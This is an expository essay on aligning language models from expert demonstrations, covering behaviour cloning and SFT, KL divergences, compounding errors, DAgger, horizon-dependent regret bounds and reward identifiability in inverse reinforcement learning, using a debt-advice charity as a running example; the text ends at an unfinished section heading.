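# Aligning a model from expert demonstrations: how much the data can teach, and what a mismatch between demonstrator and model does

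## What it means to align a model by demonstration

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a system a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars and helicopter flight, and developers of language models use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It is appealing because, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing the desired behaviour is simple in many domains, while writing a rule that scores it correctly is hard. The same holds for alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its designers and users intend. For example, many people can give good advice, though few could define it exactly.

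A language model needs this kind of training because its first stage, pretraining, teaches it only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. This further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with copying demonstrations.

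Suppose a charity that helps people in debt wants an assistant to answer written questions. The charity has several thousand replies by one careful adviser. She asks for missing facts before she gives advice, admits when she is unsure, and sends clients to a solicitor when a court date is near. Each question and her reply form one demonstration, and she is the demonstrator, or expert. The charity trains a pretrained model on all the demonstrations. Do they contain enough information to produce an assistant that behaves as well as she does?

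### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Imitation theory describes the adviser and the assistant in the same terms. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is what the decision-maker does in it. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one full run of states and actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it.

These terms apply directly to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus everything written so far as the state and the next token as the action, so a reply of 200 tokens is a trajectory with horizon 200. Each new state is the old one with the chosen token added, so an early choice remains part of the model's input for the rest of the reply.

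A reward function scores behaviour. For the charity it might give 1 to a reply that leaves the client correctly and safely advised, and 0 to any other. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy earns on average. Foster and colleagues measure an imitator by its regret,

J(π_expert) − J(π_model),

which is the reward lost by putting the model in the expert's place. The learner never observes this reward. It sees only what the expert did, and inferring the reward from her behaviour is a separate and harder problem. Nor do Foster and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal: the yardstick is her performance, whatever that happens to be.

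Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate an expert. It uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained language model, with each token as an action.

### The log loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the adviser, and the standard choice is the log loss. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_H, it is

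loss = −[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})].

This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the adviser's exact reply, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. Minimizing the sum is maximum likelihood estimation.

Say a client asks, "Should I sign the settlement today?" and the adviser writes "Not yet." The reply is three tokens, counting the full stop. Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.5, then "yet" 0.8, then the full stop 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 ≈ 1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 for the whole reply. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the three probabilities. If they reach 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.38.

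The 0.8 for "yet" is the model's probability given that the reply began with the adviser's "Not". If the model were writing on its own, it might begin with "Yes", and the loss doesn't measure what it would write next. The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the other half of the first token's probability among other words. The first term would be 0.69 whether all of that half were on "Yes" or all of it on "Wait", though opening with "Yes" could cost the client a good deal of money and opening with "Wait" is harmless. More demonstrations help, since some of the adviser's other replies will begin with "Wait" and few with "Yes". But the model learns the difference only from how often she writes each word, because the demonstrations don't mark one error as worse than another.

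### Two directions of KL divergence

The adviser does not answer the same question the same way every time, so the model has to match a distribution of replies. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. It is zero only when p and q agree everywhere, and it generally changes when p and q trade places.

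Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that minimising the log loss has the same solution as minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(expert‖model). The average log loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the expert's replies. Training the model does not change this entropy, which measures how much the expert's replies vary. The reverse KL divergence, KL(model‖expert), weights each reply by how often the model produces it.

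The choice matters when the model cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose the adviser answers a question in three ways, with the frequencies below, and training can produce only Model A or Model B.

| | Adviser | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a missing fact | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Gives a hedged answer | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Guesses | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| KL(adviser‖model) | | 0.31 | 1.57 |
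| KL(model‖adviser) | | 0.78 | 0.62 |

SFT picks Model A, which guesses thirty times as often as the adviser. Forward KL is high when the model rarely does something she does often, as Model B rarely gives the hedged answer, but it penalizes additions fairly lightly. Reverse KL picks Model B, which leaves out half of what she does but rarely does anything she would not. Researchers call these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking, respectively. The example is artificial, since a real model has far more than two options and one that could copy the adviser perfectly would bring both divergences to zero. Still, it shows that a model can have a low log loss and do a fair amount that the expert almost never did. A drawback of reverse KL is that it requires replies sampled from the model and the probability that the expert would have given each one, and a file of old letters does not contain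 those probabilities.

### Two meanings of "enough signal"

People who ask whether demonstrations carry enough signal may have either of two standards in mind. The first is parity with the expert, which means that the assistant does about as well as she would on the kind of questions she answered, so that the regret defined above is small. The second is good conduct in use, which means that the assistant behaves as its designers want wherever people end up using it. Most of the theory is about parity, although most of the worry about alignment is about conduct in use.

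A model can reach parity with the expert and still behave badly in use. The expert may be flawed, in which case a perfect copy has zero regret but repeats her faults. A deeper problem is that users will ask questions the demonstrations don't cover. Two assistants could respond identically to every debt question the adviser ever received. They would have the same log loss and the same regret on those questions, and no calculation on the demonstrations could distinguish them. Yet if someone asked how to hide assets from a creditor, one might decline while the other drafted a plan.

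*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states the general form of the problem. Two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training arrives at depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on the model's inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another that fits equally well. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), goes further and holds that these biases, rather than the loss on the training data, govern how a model acts on new kinds of input. It lists how design choices shape these biases as an open problem.

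Shah and colleagues also give a case that involves only demonstrations. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once all values were known. The examples fit "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well. Gopher is an old model, and it saw the dialogues in its prompt and was not trained on them, so the case is weak evidence of how often fine-tuned models fail this way today. But the examples themselves were ambiguous, so a stronger model given the same ten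 would have to resolve the ambiguity by some other means.

More recent work suggests that the side effects of fine-tuning are hard to foresee even when the lesson is a good one. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time, taken from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models. For the SFT runs, they generated 5,000 prompts per value and kept only the replies that followed it. They then tested each model in scenarios that set two values against each other, and measured how far its adherence to all the other values had moved. Across the SFT runs and a parallel set of runs on preference data, the similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how training on one changed adherence to the other. Measuring similarity from the models' internal activations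 instead raised the correlation to 0.45, which still leaves much unexplained. The exact figures deserve some caution because another language model did the scoring. For the charity, this means that training on prudence about debt may well shift the assistant's candour or its respect for privacy, and the plain meaning of "prudence" is a poor guide to the direction of the shift.

### How the demonstrator and the model can differ

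If the assistant were identical to the adviser and did the same job in the same setting, the two standards would mostly agree, except where she made mistakes. In practice, the assistant and the adviser differ in four ways.

- The states they reach. Writing on its own, the assistant opens with a confident guess that the adviser would never have made, and must then continue a half-written reply unlike any in the file.
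- What they know and can do. The adviser read the client's bank statements before she wrote "you can afford this plan", while the assistant sees only the client's message and learns to write such sentences with nothing to check them against.
- The expert's errors. The adviser misremembers a filing deadline in some of her letters, and the assistant learns the wrong date along with her good manners.
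- The tasks. The charity puts the assistant on its public website, where people ask about medication and evictions, which never came up in the adviser's work.

The difference in states is called covariate shift. It can compound, because one odd token leads to a state in which the next error is more likely. I would distinguish it from the difference in tasks, called deployment shift, though both put the model in unfamiliar situations. Covariate shift arises from the model's own outputs, even when every question is of a familiar type, whereas deployment shift comes from the tasks the model is given, so a model that copied the adviser's letters perfectly would still face it.

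### Where SFT stands in current practice

Developers seldom rely on demonstrations alone. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following. Preference learning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons in which a person marks the better of two replies, and training shifts the model towards the kind of reply that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Comparisons include examples of what not to write, which the adviser's file lacks. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own attempts, so the training covers states that the model actually reaches.

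*Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta, 2026) describes a model trained with SFT, then on-policy distillation, and then reinforcement learning. During distillation, a larger model called Muse Spark scores the smaller model's own outputs token by token. The SFT data mix human and synthetic examples, and Muse Spark does much of the demonstrating, as current practice often uses another model as the demonstrator.

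Much of Meta's recipe seems designed to address the mismatches above. Meta discards demonstrations in which the teacher failed at the task, and excludes bad tool calls from the training signal even when the teacher eventually succeeded. It builds simulated inboxes, calendars and contacts so that the demonstrations resemble the intended use. It justifies on-policy distillation by the shift between the training text and the model's own text, and reports that this distillation consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

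In one case, they create a mismatch on purpose. To teach discretion with personal data, they give Muse Spark special instructions while it writes the demonstrations, then delete those instructions before training, so that the student learns to act as if it had received them. This is plausible when the same guidance applies in every case, because the student can learn it as a habit. A habit can't replace the adviser's bank statements, because they differ from client to client.

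*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of post-training, describes a search agent that needed SFT before its output was well-formed enough to grade in reinforcement learning. It also argues that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate, but not what they can judge without being able to demonstrate, and that a model can't surpass its demonstrator. That last limit seems too strict as a general rule. It applies when a model faithfully copies everything the expert did, but if developers first remove the expert's errors, as Meta's did with their teacher's, the student may make fewer of them. Zeng and colleagues report the common finding that models trained with SFT alone do worse than models that go on to reinforcement learning against a learned reward. They attribute this partly to exploration, which can find better replies than any in the demonstrations, and add that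 demonstrations typically cost more to collect than comparisons.

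## When copying an expert's choices is enough

The lower of the charity's two standards is to match the adviser, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when copying meets it. For over a decade, the accepted answer depended heavily on the length of the task. A model that copies each choice almost perfectly still makes occasional mistakes, and an early mistake in a long reply can spoil everything after it. Long tasks therefore seemed to need either a huge number of demonstrations or an expert who stays available to answer questions. Foster and colleagues overturned much of that answer, although the older theorem behind it is still correct.

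### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the difficulty to supervised learning's assumption that test cases come from the same source as training cases. The assumption can hold for a program that sorts photographs, but it can fail for a policy, because the policy's actions affect which states it sees next. Ross and Bagnell showed that regret can then grow with the square of the horizon.

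Syed and Schapire prove the same kind of bound with a short argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. Suppose the expert and the model are both deterministic, meaning each always takes the same action in a given state. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability per step that the model would choose a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert reaches.

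Consider one full run by the expert. The chance that the model would disagree with her somewhere in it is at most Hε, since the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. On every other run the model makes the same choices, reaches the same states and earns the same reward. On a run with a disagreement, anything may follow, and the worst case is that the model forfeits the whole reward, which is at most H. So

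regret ≤ Hε × H = εH².

Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of leaving the right course at each step, never returns to it, and loses 1 for each step off course. The chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected loss is the sum of these chances over all H steps. If the model instead recovers immediately after each error, the expected loss is only 0.001 × H.

| Horizon | Loss with no recovery | Loss with immediate recovery | Bound εH² |
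|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

When a task is ten times as long, the model that can't recover spends about 75 times as many steps off course, on average. The increase is less than a hundredfold because a run can leave the course only once, and 63% of the longer runs have done so by the end. The bound allows for a slightly worse case, in which the model makes all its errors at the first step. An average error rate of ε per step then permits an error chance of Hε at that step, and each error ruins all H steps. Ross and Bagnell gave an example of this kind, so no one can improve the bound in general without further assumptions.

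### DAgger: asking about the model's own mistakes

The two loss columns differ only in whether the model recovers. A good expert's demonstrations seldom show how to recover, because she seldom gets into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, encountered this problem in the game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, and more demonstrations did not help because none started from that position.

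Their remedy is the algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It uses online imitation, in which the learner can ask the expert about states that the model reaches. Behaviour cloning is offline, meaning it works from a fixed dataset. DAgger works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on her demonstrations.
2. The current policy performs the task, mistakes included.
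3. For every state that the policy reached, the expert states what she would have done there.
4. The learner adds these answers to all the data collected so far and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the learner keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the charity's case, the assistant might draft a reply that opens with "Yes, sign it today." The adviser would never have written this, but she can show how to continue from it, perhaps by withdrawing the advice and asking to see the settlement. Her answer goes into the file as an example of how to recover from a bad opening.

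The learner can also let the expert make some of the choices in step 2 during early rounds. Otherwise a poor first policy may fill the data with states that a better one would never visit. In the Mario experiment, keeping the expert involved after the first round made only a small difference. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the player travelled an average of 3,030 units when the expert's share of the choices halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert made choices only in the first round.

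Ross and colleagues found larger differences between DAgger and plain cloning. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space. The cloned driver kept falling off no matter how many laps the human drove, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the driver never fell. Another task, closer to text, was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as an input. There, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. An earlier wrong guess probably does less harm in this task because the program also receives the image of the current letter.

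How much DAgger can help depends on how costly a single mistake is. Foster and colleagues express this with a recoverability parameter, μ. Write Q(x, a) for the total reward one can expect after taking action a in state x and letting the expert handle everything from then on. Then

μ = the largest value, over all states x and actions a, of Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a).

μ is the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is 1 in the example with immediate recovery, but it can be as large as H when even the expert can't recover from the mistake.

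Ross and colleagues turn this into a bound by replacing the expert with the model one step at a time. The model makes the first k choices in a run and the expert makes the rest, so raising k from 0 to H takes the run from entirely the expert's to entirely the model's. Each increase of one in k hands a single choice to the model, which adds at most μ to the regret, and adds nothing if the two would agree. Summing the H changes gives a regret of at most μHε, where ε is now the disagreement rate on states that the model itself reaches, which are the states where DAgger collects its data.

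If the model can recover from a mistake immediately, this bound grows in proportion to H. If mistakes are irreversible, the bound is as bad as before, so DAgger can teach a model to recover only where recovery is possible. For example, an automated agent may be unable to get back a payment it has already sent, whereas a clumsy sentence in a draft does little harm.

### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

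Both bounds so far take the error rate ε as given. Working out how many demonstrations a model needs requires estimating its error rate after training. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| its size, and n the number of demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent, a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction p of cases matches her on all n with probability at most e^(−pn). The probability that at least one policy this bad matches her on all n is therefore at most |Π|e^(−pn), which becomes small once p is somewhat above ln|Π|/n. With a million policies and 1,400 demonstrations, ln|Π|/n is about 0.01.

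The classical analysis put this estimate in place of ε. Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. Leaving out constants, the regret bounds are

cloning: RH · log|Π|/n

DAgger: μH · log|Π|/n.

When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H, so the bound for cloning is quadratic in the horizon, while DAgger's is linear if μ is small. This comparison gave researchers a strong reason to prefer online methods, though many developers kept using cloning because it was simpler and took fewer resources.

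### Why whole trajectories change the answer

Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the log loss doesn't have to pay the extra factor of H. For a deterministic expert who is among the candidate policies, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Suppose the total reward for each reply is at most 1, training chooses from a million policies, and δ is 0.05. Then 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the regret to about 0.1, whether the replies are 50 or 5,000 tokens long.

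The reason is easiest to see when the model is also deterministic and training finds a policy that matches every demonstration at every step. Each demonstration then tests the policy on one whole run. By the argument above, the policy would disagree with the expert at some step in at most about log|Π|/n of her new runs. Disagreeing reduces the total reward of a run by at most R, so the regret is at most about R · log|Π|/n, with no factor of H.

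The classical argument has an extra factor of H because it combines two worst cases that can't both occur. It first sets the error rate per step at log|Π|/n, which is realistic if errors are concentrated, so that the policy is wrong at nearly every step of a few runs and right in all the others. It then multiplies by H to get the number of runs that contain an error, which is realistic if each error falls in a different run. But errors spread out this way show up in many more demonstrations, so they are easier to detect. At H = 1,000, the model in the worked example departs from the expert in 63% of runs, so it would match ten demonstrations from start to finish only about once in 22,000 attempts.

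Ross and Bagnell's theorem therefore remains true for any given ε, but with a fixed number of demonstrations, ε can shrink as the runs get longer. Each additional step is another chance to detect a faulty policy, and when errors are spread thinly, the ε of the policies that go undetected shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/H. This cancels one of the two factors of H.

The model and the expert produce exactly the same run until their first disagreement, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. The demonstrations therefore show how often the model will depart from the expert's choices when the charity uses it on its own, despite the covariate shift between the expert's runs and the model's. They don't show what the model will do after that, so the proof assumes that it loses everything.

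Real language models assign probabilities to tokens and never match a file of letters perfectly, so the full proof needs a more gradual measure of agreement. The log loss provides one: since it scores whole replies, minimising it fits a distribution over whole trajectories. Write p for the expert's probability of a trajectory and q for the model's. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

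Σ (√p − √q)²,

summed over all trajectories, and standard results on maximum likelihood put it at no more than 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues then prove that the regret is at most 4R times this distance.

Stopping training slightly short of the best fit also does less harm with the log loss than with a count of wrong steps. A shortfall of size e can reduce performance by about RHe if the loss is the average share of wrong steps, but only by about Re if it is the log loss. However, the log-loss shortfall is measured over a whole reply. If a model's loss stays a fixed amount above the best attainable value on every token, that shortfall grows with the length of the reply, so the reduction in performance again depends on the horizon.

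I also don't think a million candidate policies is realistic. Counting every possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters makes ln|Π| about 11 billion, and the formula would give no useful guarantee until the charity had collected nearly 90 billion letters. Developers fine-tune useful assistants on thousands of examples, so the effective range of choice must be far narrower than this count. Foster and colleagues leave open the right way to measure complexity for general policy classes. For now, the theorem is better evidence of how the need for data grows with length than of how many letters a particular assistant needs.

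### Parameter sharing, and where DAgger still wins

log|Π| can also depend on the horizon H. Much of the older theory allowed a separate policy for each step, as Syed and Schapire did when they trained one classifier per time step. The size of Π is then the product of H separate sizes, so log|Π| is a sum of H terms. In the table, Π₁ is the set of choices for one step. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, instead uses the same parameters for every token, so what it learns at the fifth token also affects the sixth.

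| Regret of log-loss cloning, deterministic expert | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | log\|Π\|/n | H · log\|Π₁\|/n |
| Reward up to 1 at every step | H · log\|Π\|/n | H² · log\|Π₁\|/n |

The classical quadratic growth remains in the bottom right corner, where DAgger has an advantage because its bound replaces R with μ. Foster and colleagues show that no such general advantage exists when parameters are shared. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which mistakes are easy to recover from (μ = 1) and every step can earn a reward. Any method, online or offline, has an expected regret of at least a constant times H/n on some version of this problem.

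DAgger can still do better than cloning on particular problems. In another two-step task constructed by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and her second is simple. A cloner needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern. DAgger can get the first action wrong, ask the expert what to do next, and learn to recover at the second step after a handful of questions. An adviser whose letters open with elaborate, unpredictable pleasantries would pose a similar problem, if a plain opening served the client equally well. Foster and colleagues concede that their example is contrived, and they expect online feedback to have practical benefits that the theory doesn't yet capture.

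### Experts who vary their answers

The adviser isn't deterministic. She might write "Not yet" on Monday and "Wait" on Tuesday in answer to the same question, so a single disagreement no longer proves that a policy is wrong. The learner has to estimate how often she does each thing, and such estimates improve slowly, like an estimate of a coin's bias. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret bound becomes

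√(σ² · log|Π|/n) + R · log|Π|/n.

Here σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the reward. It is the expected sum, over the steps of a run, of the squared gap between the value of the action she chose and the average value of her choices at that point. If "Not yet" and "Wait" serve the client equally well, the choice between them adds nothing to σ². If all her variation is like this, σ² is zero and the faster rate applies again. Otherwise the first term dominates once n is large, and halving the regret takes about four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

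Syed and Schapire had found a similar split. Their bound for an arbitrary expert grows with √ε, while their bound for a nearly optimal one grows with ε, plus a term for how far she falls short of the optimum. They imagine an optimal expert who tosses a coin to choose between two actions in every state. Since she is optimal, both actions must be too, so a model that always takes the first one performs as well as she does, even though it disagrees with her half the time.

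For varied experts, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the horizon H again when every step carries a reward. R then equals H, and since σ² can be as large as R², the number may grow with H². Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the expert. If no single choice raises or lowers the total reward by much, the number grows only linearly with H.

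### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In each task, the expert was a neural network. The imitator had the same architecture, so it could represent the expert exactly, but it started from new random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every task length.

In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's regret for a given number of demonstrations stayed roughly the same. In the Atari game Beamrider, regret fell slightly as the horizon rose. A suggested explanation for the fall is that a longer run contains more examples, and the theory doesn't rule out such a gain.

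In the language task, regret did rise with the horizon. A small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and earned 1 for a valid string and 0 for any other. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the task, since longer strings require a more complex policy and so a larger log|Π|. As evidence, they show that the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for its complexity, also grew with H. They saw a milder version of both trends in a simple driving game. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not vary complexity and length separately, and longer outputs did the most harm in the only experiment that involves text. Many real writing tasks probably resemble the brackets more than the walking figure, since a ten-page letter of advice is harder to plan than a paragraph.

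These results seem to conflict with the cloned kart that kept falling off its track. The kart most likely failed because its controller was a linear function of a 25 × 19 pixel image, and perhaps no such function can steer as a human does. The walking figure's imitator, by contrast, was designed so that it could match its expert.

Walker2d may also make the theory look better than it should in one respect. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews results on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as a steering angle, and reports that errors there can compound exponentially whatever the learning procedure. The argument about whole runs gives less protection there because a copied angle is almost never exactly right, so practically every run contains a disagreement. Text avoids this particular problem because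 tokens are discrete.

### What the guarantee requires

The first requirement is realizability, which means that some policy in Π reproduces the expert's behaviour. If none does, extra demonstrations can't remove the misfit. The bound in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, has a separate misfit term that stays the same as n grows. Such a misfit can arise when an adviser consults documents that the model never sees.

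The total reward must also have a modest range. If the charity grades each reply once, from 0 to 1, then R is 1. Suppose the assistant can also move clients' money, and one bad transfer does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary replies do good. Then R is about 10,000, and the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations. A model can imitate very well on average and still make a rare error that outweighs all its good work. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the same two conditions, limits on the reward range and on the complexity of the policy class, for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon.

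The demonstrations have to come from the expert the model is supposed to match. If a trainee wrote a third of the letters, cloning trains the model to match a mixture of the two writers. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when errors are scattered through the demonstrations, the number needed to match the error-free expert can grow exponentially with their length.

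Finally, the questions in use must come from the same distribution as the questions in the file. Suppose one letter in a thousand concerns bankruptcy, and the assistant fails every bankruptcy client but matches the adviser on everything else. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, the assistant's regret on the adviser's usual mix of questions is at most 0.001. If a fifth of the visitors to the charity's website ask about bankruptcy, the regret there can reach 0.2. The theorem gives no limit on regret for subjects that never came up in the letters.

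Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the learner matches the expert, good or bad. A fraudster's letters would satisfy the conditions as well as the adviser's. The guarantee also covers every reward function with range R at once, because it relies on closeness between whole distributions of behaviour. The charity cares about only one of those functions, so it may not need such a faithful copy. A less faithful one might be enough if the reward were known to belong to some small class.

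## What demonstrations leave open about the expert's goals

Cloning doesn't require any view about what the adviser was trying to achieve, which is convenient while the assistant answers her usual questions. But on a question she never answered, the charity wants the assistant to do what she would have wanted, and her letters are only indirect evidence of that. When she refers a client to a solicitor, her letter shows that she found referral acceptable, but not whether a phone call to the court would have done as well, because she wrote only one reply. It may also leave out her reason, which could be that the law is complicated, that the charity's insurer insists on a referral, or that she dislikes court work. Her letters would be the same in each case, but what the assistant should do when no solicitor is available depends on the reason.

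Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function behind someone's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an inferred reward can be false and still help a machine imitate someone. But if the aim is to learn what the person wants, the inferred reward has to be close to the true one.

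### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

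Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the reward the expert can expect from s′ onwards. The condition means that no other action leads to higher expected future reward than the expert's. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it whatever the expert does, because both sides are then zero and the expert has no reason to prefer one action over another.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) exclude this case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* with a stronger assumption, that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. If the adviser cared about nothing, every action would be optimal, so the file would include insults and blank pages. They then ask which changes to her reward would leave her behaviour unchanged, and so be undetectable even with unlimited demonstrations.

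One such change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. The adviser can't change the starting state, so her best actions stay the same. For example, ignoring the discount, the same advice is best whether the reward is 1 when a client clears her debts, or 0.4 when she first lists them and 0.6 when she clears them, with the 0.4 subtracted if she gives up.

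Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action also leaves the expert's choices unchanged, as long as the average stays constant. Suppose that half of all creditors accept when the adviser writes to propose a payment plan. Goal A gives a reward of 1 if the creditor accepts and 0 if he refuses, and goal B does the reverse. Writing has an average reward of 0.5 under both goals. If the alternative is to refer the client to a helpline, which has a reward of 0.4 under both, the adviser writes under either goal, so her choices are consistent even with goal B, which perversely rewards refusal.

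An expert who always picks the best action also doesn't reveal how much better it is than the alternatives. The helpline might be worth 0.4 or −1,000, and she would write to the creditor in both cases. An expert who sometimes errs can reveal more about her goals, but only if the observer knows the exact pattern of her errors. IRL researchers often assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). The advantage is how the action's value compares with that of the best one, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 1 and she writes to creditors three times as often as she uses the helpline, their values differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, her policy leaves open only potential shaping and the shifting of reward between outcomes. They concede that people rarely fit either the optimal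 or the Boltzmann-rational model perfectly.

Finally, an optimal expert's demonstrations barely constrain the reward in states she never visits. The main restriction is that the reward can't be so high in those states that she would have gone out of her way to reach them.

### When the ambiguity does harm

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the charity uses the inferred reward to work out the best policy for the adviser's own situation, because the same actions are best there under every reward that remains open. Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test. A source of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose.

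Demonstrations can fail this test when conditions change. Suppose the charity opens an office in a region where 90% of creditors accept payment plans.

| Expected reward | Half of creditors accept | 90% accept |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the creditor, goal A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Write to the creditor, goal B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Refer to the helpline, either goal | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An assistant that had inferred goal B would stop writing to creditors in the one place where writing works best.

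Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's outcome probabilities change, however slightly, then for any number we choose, some reward function fits everything the expert did before and gives the action that expected reward under the new conditions. In the example, if x is the reward for acceptance and y the reward for refusal, the old behaviour requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and the new conditions add 0.9x + 0.1y = the chosen number. These two equations have a solution whatever number is chosen. For example, writing is worth −10 in the new region if x is −12.625 and y is 13.625.

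The theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards, so it makes small changes look more dangerous than they probably are. If the acceptance rate moves only from 50% to 51%, the rewards must be −24.5 and 25.5 to make a letter worth 0. If the rewards x and y have to lie between 0 and 1, the new value of writing stays between 0.49 and 0.51. For the move to 90%, the same limit allows anything from 0.1 to 0.9. With a sensible limit on rewards, the possible harm therefore grows with the size of the change. Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem also requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

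Within a single reply, a language model doesn't face changes of this kind, because choosing a token has only one possible result. But the questions it receives can change, and so can the way clients and creditors react to the finished reply. Skalse and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible when the new situations are very different from the old ones. The learned reward then depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning method.

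Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity about the expert's goals, a result Skalse and Abate credit to Cao and colleagues (2021). If the charity had letters from both regions, it would see the adviser write to creditors in both, and goal B would no longer fit. Adding a different kind of data from the same environment may help less, because most of the kinds that Skalse and colleagues studied seem to leave similar ambiguities.

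### When the expert may be irrational

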